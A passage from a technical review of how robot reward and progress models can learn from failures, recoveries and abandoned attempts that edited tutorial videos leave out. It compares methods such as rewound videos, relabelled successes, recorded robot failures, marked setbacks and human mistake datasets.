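Elapsed time still affects the model through t/T. From the edited tap video, the model would learn that finishing movements belong in the second half. A robot halfway through an hour-long job in real time is still fitting the tap, so the model could predict the wrong movements and withhold reward for good work. Replacing t/T with a label anchored to the stage of the task would reduce this error.

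### Events that stay missing

Suppose the maker cuts 39 minutes from a video of a man fitting a tap and adds a caption giving the exact length of the cut. A program can find the cut and restore the missing time to the timeline. But the man may have worked steadily for those 39 minutes, or he may have fitted the tap, found a leak, taken it out and started again. The frames on either side of the cut could look the same in both cases. The stage labels would also be the same, and a motion model can learn only from the movements that remain on screen.

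An unusually long gap is weak evidence of trouble. If most people fit this kind of tap in 20 minutes, a learner could treat a longer gap as a sign that something went wrong, but it couldn't distinguish a leak from a phone call. Filling the gap with a video generator wouldn't recover the missing events either. A generator trained on tutorials would probably show the tap being fitted without problems, because few tutorials show anything else.

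## Supplying the missing failures and recoveries

If a tap video leaves out the leak, researchers have to find examples of leaks, drops and second attempts elsewhere. They can create artificial failures from successful recordings with almost no effort, let a robot fail during practice, or record robots and people making real mistakes. The sources that take little effort mainly improve estimates of task progress. Evidence about difficulty and failure tolerance is harder to collect because it depends on how often people really fail and when they stop.

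### Playing a success backwards

The cheapest method needs only the successful videos. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, train a progress model on successful robot demonstrations and partly reverse some of them. From a video with T frames, the program picks a random frame i, keeps everything up to that point, and then adds some of the preceding frames in reverse order. It discards the rest. On the way forward, frame t has the usual progress label t/T. After t reversed frames, the label is

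(i − t)/T

so it falls at the same rate as it rose. If frame i shows a robot that has just grasped a cup, the rewound video looks like a robot that grasps the cup and then loses it.

The team tested the model on 17 simulated tasks it hadn't trained on. For each task, they collected failures, near-successes and successes from robots at different stages of learning, and checked whether the model ranked the three groups correctly. The rank correlation was 0.82 with rewinding and 0.56 without it. On the training demonstrations, both versions correlated perfectly with elapsed time, so testing only on those demonstrations wouldn't have shown any benefit from rewinding. RoboCLIP, whose underlying network learned from HowTo100M tutorials, scored 0.00 on the same ranking.

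When Zhang and colleagues told the model the position of every frame, the correlation between its progress estimates and time on new demonstrations rose from 0.79 to 0.85, but its score for ranking attempts fell from 0.82 to 0.71. They suspect that the model took the frame-counting shortcut and learned to predict rising progress whatever the video showed. The final model therefore receives a position marker only for the first frame.

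An hour of practice with this reward raised a two-armed robot's average success rate on five real tasks from 12% to 68%. The robot also earned a bonus each time a person signalled a success, so the progress estimates weren't its only feedback.

The main objection is that many household actions make no sense in reverse. A rewound drilling video, for example, shows a drill closing a hole in the wall. Zhang and colleagues accept that some of their sequences are physically implausible, but argue that a robot will never encounter them, so the wrong rewards for them shouldn't matter. This is a reasonable answer to the objection, but it doesn't supply the real failures that are still missing, such as a cracked sink. *Event2Reward* points out that reversing frames can't create a failure state that wasn't in the original video.

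Objects also move differently in real mistakes than in rewound video. A dropped cup falls in a fraction of a second and may roll away, whereas in a rewound video the gripper gently carries the cup back to where it started. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* makes a similar objection and adds that reversal doesn't necessarily reproduce how a robot recovers.

Rewinding would be even less reliable on edited tutorials. At a jump cut, a fitted tap would suddenly vanish and leave a bare sink. The labels would also fall by the wrong amount. Rewinding any 15 seconds of the five-minute tap video lowers the label by 0.05. Those 15 seconds represent ten minutes of work, or a sixth of the job, during the fitting stage, but only 50 seconds of work during preparation. The model would learn to treat both losses as equally serious.

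Rewinding helps a model estimate task progress because it shows that progress can fall. It provides no evidence about difficulty, since the program sets how often the failures occur. It can't help with failure tolerance either, because nobody in a rewound video is deciding whether to try again.

### Shortening a success or changing its instruction

Lee and colleagues manufactured failures for RoboReward, which scores whole attempts from 1 to 5, by clipping videos and by relabelling them.

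The program clips a video by ending it at a set point early, midway or late in the attempt, and keeps the original instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot now ends with the pepper in the air.

Relabelling changes the instruction but not the video. A vision-language model first describes the successful video in detail. Further model calls propose tasks that the same actions would complete only partly or not at all. If the robot put a pepper in a pot on the stove, the video gets partial credit for "place pepper in the shelf" because the robot did move the pepper, and the minimum score for "clean the pot on the stove". A final model call rejects examples whose instruction doesn't fit the scene or whose score doesn't match the scoring guide. Clipped videos go through the same check.

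This process produced 54,135 examples. People checked the test examples but not the training examples. Adding the training examples made the smaller RoboReward model much more accurate overall, but made almost no difference on RoboArena's natural failures.

One likely reason is that neither operation shows a mistake. A clipped video stops in the middle of competent work, and a relabelled video shows competent work on a different job. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) describe a case where a robot drops a marker on its way to a pen holder and RoboReward's progress estimate stays high. When they used RoboReward to train a robot, RoboReward also frequently gave the top score for the wrong task, such as picking up the wrong object. Relabelling should have prevented that error, so its effect evidently doesn't always carry over to new scenes.

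Clipping would suit edited tutorials better than rewinding does, because the score depends on the final frame. A clip that ends with a newly fitted tap in place should get the same score whether the fitting took 1 minute on screen or 40. A preview of the finished tap at the start could still cause the model to make errors.

Like rewinding, these methods help only with task progress. They teach a model to tell finished work from unfinished work and the right task from the wrong one, but the researchers' settings determine how many examples of each it sees.

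### Using the robot's own attempts

A robot learning by trial and error produces failures anyway, and researchers can use them without labelling each one. Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PROGRESSOR*, train a model to compare the current frame of a video with its first frame and a goal frame. For frames i, j and g in that order, the progress label of frame j is

(j − i)/(g − i)

or the share of the distance from start to goal that the video has covered. The training videos show experts succeeding, so the model may overrate the clumsy states a beginner reaches.

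To correct this, the team uses a method they call push-back, which lowers the model's scores for the robot's own attempts as the robot practises. If the model gives a frame from one of these attempts a score of μ, the frame's new training target is 0.9μ. Expert frames keep their original labels, so the model learns to score the expert's behaviour more highly than the robot's.

In simulation, push-back helped a lot with difficult tasks such as opening a door and using a hammer, but it hurt performance on a simple reaching task. The robot reached a high success rate after a tenth of its training, then its performance declined, and the decline was smaller without push-back. Ayalew and colleagues suspect that the model kept penalising the robot even when it behaved much like the expert. If the model's output matched each new target exactly and nothing raised the score again, seven rounds would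 cut the score of a perfect attempt by more than half.

Push-back therefore assumes that whatever the robot does is worse than what the expert did, and it never checks whether an attempt failed. The assumption is usually true at the start of training and becomes less true as the robot improves.

The team's test on a real robot arm worked differently and didn't use push-back. They trained the model on about 1.29 million frames from EPIC-KITCHENS and then left it unchanged. For each of four tasks, operators steered the arm through 20 successful demonstrations and 20 failed ones. A policy learned to imitate all 40, with each action weighted by

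exp(0.1 × r)

where r is the reward model's score for that moment. The policy weighted by PROGRESSOR had the highest success rate on all four tasks, ahead of policies weighted by VIP or by R3M, another model trained on Ego4D, and of one that weighted everything equally.

This is encouraging for reward models trained on continuous human video, since PROGRESSOR had not been trained on any robot failures. But the failures were mild. The gripper missed the drawer handle by a few centimetres, or pushed a block halfway to a cup and stopped. Each task had only one kind of failure, so the operators presumably staged them. None broke anything or undid finished work, and a model could detect most of them because the final scene didn't look like the goal.

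The robot's own attempts help estimate progress and, if researchers keep a full count, difficulty for that robot. If an arm fails to turn a pancake in 80 of 100 attempts, its success rate is about 20%, but a cook with a spatula may find the same job easy. The attempts don't reveal anyone's failure tolerance, because the robot keeps going until its program stops it.

### Comparing recorded attempts

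Recorded failures are harder to label than successes. If a robot carries a cup halfway to a shelf and drops it, few people could say whether it completed 10% or 30% of the task, but nearly everyone would agree that it did worse than a robot that put the cup on the shelf. Robometer learns from comparisons like this. Its training data include more than a million recordings of 21 types of robot, along with some videos of people.

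The model receives two videos and an instruction, and predicts which video does the job better. One kind of pair contrasts a success with a failure at the same task. Another contrasts videos of different tasks, where the better one matches the instruction. A third contrasts a normal video with a rewound copy. Training minimises

−log q

where q is the probability the model gives to the better video. Both videos have eight frames, so the model can't judge quality by length. Successful recordings also supply ordinary position labels, which give the scores a scale from 0 to 1.

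Liang and colleagues tested three versions on 976 new recordings from three universities. The ranking score in the table is the share of pairs in the correct order minus the share in the wrong order.

| Training signal | Correlation with time on successes | Ranking of failed, partly successful and successful attempts | Gap in final score between successes and failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
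| Position labels and comparisons, without recorded failures | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Position labels and comparisons, with recorded failures | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The ranking score rose from about 66% of pairs in the right order to 82%, assuming there were no ties. The correlation with time hardly changed.

About 70% of the improvement in ranking came before the team added any recorded failures. In a smaller simulated experiment, most of the improvement came from the failures. The ranking score rose from 0.63 to 0.74 with manufactured comparisons, and then to 0.92 when the team added 1,929 failed attempts to 1,709 successes. Manufactured comparisons can clearly provide part of the benefit of real failures, but how much they provided differed between the two experiments.

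The better scores also helped a real robot learn. On one task, practice with Robometer's reward raised its success rate from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes, while RoboReward's raised it to 55%.

### Marking stalls, setbacks and recoveries

Comparing whole attempts doesn't show when the worse one went wrong. A robot can carry a cup almost to the shelf before dropping it, and a successful attempt may include a drop in the middle. *Event2Reward* therefore marks events within each recording. In successful attempts, it marks stalls and setbacks that the robot recovered from. In failed attempts, it marks the point where the robot stopped making progress, or a setback from which it never recovered.

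Suppose a robot drops a cup, picks it up and lifts it again. Let a be the model's score before the drop, b its score after the recovery, and p its score for a frame in between. The penalty is

max(0, p − min(a, b) + m)²

where m is a small margin. The model avoids the penalty only by scoring the dropped cup at least m below both other moments. Nobody has to decide what number a cup on the table deserves. Position labels from smooth successes set the overall scale.

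In *Event2Reward*'s controlled test on four simulated tasks, the average success rate over the course of training was 36.7% with position labels and event comparisons, 19.6% with position labels alone, and 19.4% with position labels and comparisons of whole attempts. The last result conflicts with Robometer's, in which whole-attempt comparisons helped robots learn. The disagreement isn't settled, because the experiments used different data and training methods and each team was testing its own approach. *Event2Reward* offers the plausible explanation that its robots earn reward for changes from one moment to the next, and judging a whole attempt doesn't show which moment caused a failure.

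Event comparisons aren't enough by themselves. A model that continued training on them without position labels got the direction right in 59% of comparisons involving unrecovered setbacks, but its scores varied by only about 0.002 within a recording, too little to guide a robot. The combined model got 54% of those comparisons right, and its scores varied by 0.51. A model trained on position labels alone got 42% right, so all three models missed many setbacks.

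On real robots, the full system reached 60.0% average success on three precise insertion tasks after 30 minutes of training, compared with 37.8% for Robometer. On three other tasks, the full system reached 90.0% and Robometer 81.7%. The team first adapted both reward models to each task with five successful attempts and five flawed ones. Marking the events in the five flawed attempts took a person about a minute per task. The original dataset took far more work. People inspected around 100,000 raw recordings and annotated every one they kept, independently of GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model.

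### Labels that fall during an error

*Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* takes the opposite approach and assigns a number to every frame of an error. It introduces ReSTEP, a dataset of 3,156 robot recordings, and REMORA, a progress model trained on it. Only 263 of the recordings contain mistakes, and the proportion with mistakes depends heavily on who was controlling the robot.

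| Task and controller | Recordings | Recordings with mistakes | Share with mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel handling, human operator | 1,953 | 18 | 0.9% |
| Bottle scanning, human operator | 959 | 66 | 6.9% |
| Bottle scanning, learned policy with human corrections | 244 | 179 | 73% |

The bottle task looks more than ten times as error-prone when a policy controls the robot as when a skilled operator does, but neither error rate measures how often a pharmacist would drop a bottle.

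The labels start from stages of the task, as in SARM, and normally rise at a steady rate α per frame. When annotators have marked an error that lasts L frames, the label falls instead by

β = min(α, v/L)

per frame, where v is the progress just before the error. The limit v/L stops the label from going below zero. Afterwards, the label rises fast enough to reach its normal value by the end of the stage.

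For example, suppose a stage takes 200 frames and covers progress from 0.2 to 0.6, so α is 0.002. The robot drops a bottle at frame 100, when progress is 0.4, and the error lasts 50 frames. The label falls to 0.3, then has to rise by 0.3 in the last 50 frames, which is three times its earlier rate.

The label falls further the longer an error lasts, up to that limit, however hard the error is to fix. If the robot took one second to knock over a bottle and two seconds to close its gripper on nothing, the empty grasp would lower the label more, even though it may not undo anything. *Event2Reward* counts a failed grasp as a setback only if the robot was already holding the object, which seems closer to the ordinary meaning of lost progress.

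REMORA keeps a memory of what the cameras have recorded and predicts how likely each level of progress is. When several levels seem plausible, it picks the one nearest its previous estimate, so it doesn't jump between stages that look alike. On the bottle task, this rule reduced the average error from 6.0 to 3.3 percentage points. SARM, trained on the same labels, had an error of 3.5 points and ranked the moments of an attempt slightly better (0.978 against 0.959). On parcels, REMORA's error was 1.1 points and SARM's was 1.8, but only one of the 196 test recordings contained a mistake. The new labels probably matter more than the choice of model.

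ReSTEP can teach a model what a setback and a recovery look like, but every recording ends in success. Nobody gives up on a parcel or sets a bottle aside because it is too slippery. A model that used this dataset to estimate the chance of recovering from a setback would put it at 100%.

The data behind Robometer and *Event2Reward* include attempts that ended in failure. These help correct survivorship bias in estimates of progress and, where teams kept every attempt, in estimates of how difficult a task is for a robot. But a robot recording may end because time ran out or an operator intervened, and neither shows that a person would have thought another attempt wasn't worth making.

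### Recording people's mistakes

Recordings of people are the only direct evidence of how hard people find a task and how much failure they accept. Several research datasets label human mistakes, but the way each dataset was set up affects the mistakes it contains.

CaptainCook4D shows people cooking, following the recipe in some sessions and departing from it on purpose in others. These scripted errors are useful for training a program to notice a missing ingredient or a wrong quantity, but the researchers' plan influences how often they occur. A person who spills flour because the session calls for a mistake already knows what went wrong, so the recovery may be unnaturally quick.

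In Assembly101, people assemble and take apart toy vehicles without fixed instructions, so mistakes and corrections arise naturally. This makes the data better evidence of how long it takes to find and fix an error, at least when a wrong part does no harm. A person may rebuild a toy three times but accept a slightly crooked shelf after one attempt, because another hole would damage the wall.

HoloAssist records people doing physical tasks while an instructor watches through their headset and gives spoken advice. It captures the requests for help that tutorial makers tend to cut. The instructor also affects how the task turns out by catching errors early and encouraging people who might otherwise have stopped.

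Continuous first-person recordings from homes, such as EPIC-KITCHENS, can show unscripted mistakes. But they are also selective, because volunteers favour familiar dishes and can switch the camera off when an evening goes badly. If someone abandons a repair on Saturday and tries again on Tuesday, the recording may contain only one attempt. Livestreams also preserve mistakes, but mostly those made in computer work with an audience helping.

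The recordings can still provide examples of human setbacks for progress estimates, even if the sample is unrepresentative. To estimate difficulty, researchers would need to know how people and tasks entered the sample. Failure tolerance is even harder to estimate because the recording has to continue until the person succeeds, changes the plan or stops.

### Learning from one failed video

Some failures are already online because they are entertaining. In *Track-and-Complete*, Idrees and Choi (2026) use six clips from Oops!, a dataset of accidents and failed stunts, to teach a simulated humanoid robot. The clips include a box jump, a backflip and a kick at a football. Their method, TRACC, is based on the assumptions that the start of a failed attempt is often worth copying and that the whole clip usually shows what the person wanted to do.

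The method first reconstructs the person's movements in three dimensions and fits them to the robot's body. GPT-5 looks at frames from the clip, infers the goal, proposes three reward functions for reaching it, and estimates when the attempt became unusable. The robot then trains on

r = r_task + λ × r_track

where r_task rewards progress towards the goal and r_track rewards copying the person. The weight λ starts at 0.5 and falls to zero shortly before the failure, so the robot has to finish the movement without a model to copy.

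Success rates ranged from 41.7% for the backflip to 100% for the football kick and for walking along a log. Robots trained with the task reward alone never succeeded at any of the six tasks. So in these tests, the part of the video before the failure provided information that the task reward didn't.

A video can remain useful after it starts to look wrong. GPT-5 judged that the handstand clip started to look wrong at about 2.5 to 2.8 seconds, but the robot did best when it copied the person until about 6.7 seconds. By then, copying had brought the robot upside down onto its hands, and it only had to keep its balance. For the backflip, the generated reward gave little credit for turning upside down, so when the robot stopped copying early, it often jumped backwards and landed on its feet without flipping.

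The evidence is narrow because Idrees and Choi chose clips with a useful beginning and an achievable goal, and tested everything in simulation. TRACC infers a goal from a failed video and uses that goal to help define progress, but it doesn't train a reward model to recognise failure.

Simply adding failures from accident videos to a collection of tutorials can't correct the tutorials' success rate. Suppose a researcher combines 900 successful box jumps from tutorials with 100 failed ones from accident videos. The combined success rate is 90%, but only because the researcher downloaded nine times as many successes. Editors of accident videos also prefer dramatic falls to dull failures, and they often end the clip soon after the fall, so viewers rarely find out whether the person tried again.

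### What each source leaves out

The table lists the sources roughly from cheapest to most expensive, although a single failed clip costs much less to obtain than a new set of home recordings.

| Source | Helps to estimate | Bias addressed | Bias left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful video played backwards | Progress | Estimates that only ever rise | No new failure states, unrealistic motion |
| Clipped or relabelled successes | Progress | Full marks for unfinished or wrong tasks | No real mistakes or recoveries |
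| The robot's own attempts | Progress, and difficulty for that robot | Overrated unfamiliar states | Good attempts may be penalised, no human failures |
| Comparisons with failed robot attempts | Progress | Too few failures in training | No timing for the mistake |
| Robot recordings with marked events | Progress | Missing stalls, setbacks and recoveries | Error rates depend on the robot and its controller |
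| A failed human clip | The goal that progress is measured against | Useful attempts discarded because they failed | Selection for spectacle, no later attempts |
| Human datasets with marked mistakes | Progress, and difficulty if mistakes are unscripted | Missing human errors | Scripted errors, low stakes or outside help |
| Continuous home recordings | All three, if they include the end of each attempt | Missing effort, retries and abandoned plans | Who wears the camera, and when |

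Researchers can combine these sources. Robometer already mixes rewound videos with recorded failures, and *Event2Reward* starts from successful recordings, then adds marked events. A system for household tasks could learn the basic sequence from people, common slips from easily made artificial examples, and the failures of its own gripper from practice. This would improve its progress estimates, but it would not teach the system when its owner would prefer it to stop.

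To learn why people stop, researchers could recruit participants who already plan to put up a shelf, start recording before each participant opens the toolbox, and keep every session however it ends. They would then ask each participant why they stopped. The recordings of people who quit would supply the missing upper limits on how much failure people tolerate.

Being filmed might still make people persist longer than usual. A second group could do the same job without being filmed and write down how many attempts they made and when they stopped. Comparing the two groups would give an estimate of the effect of filming.
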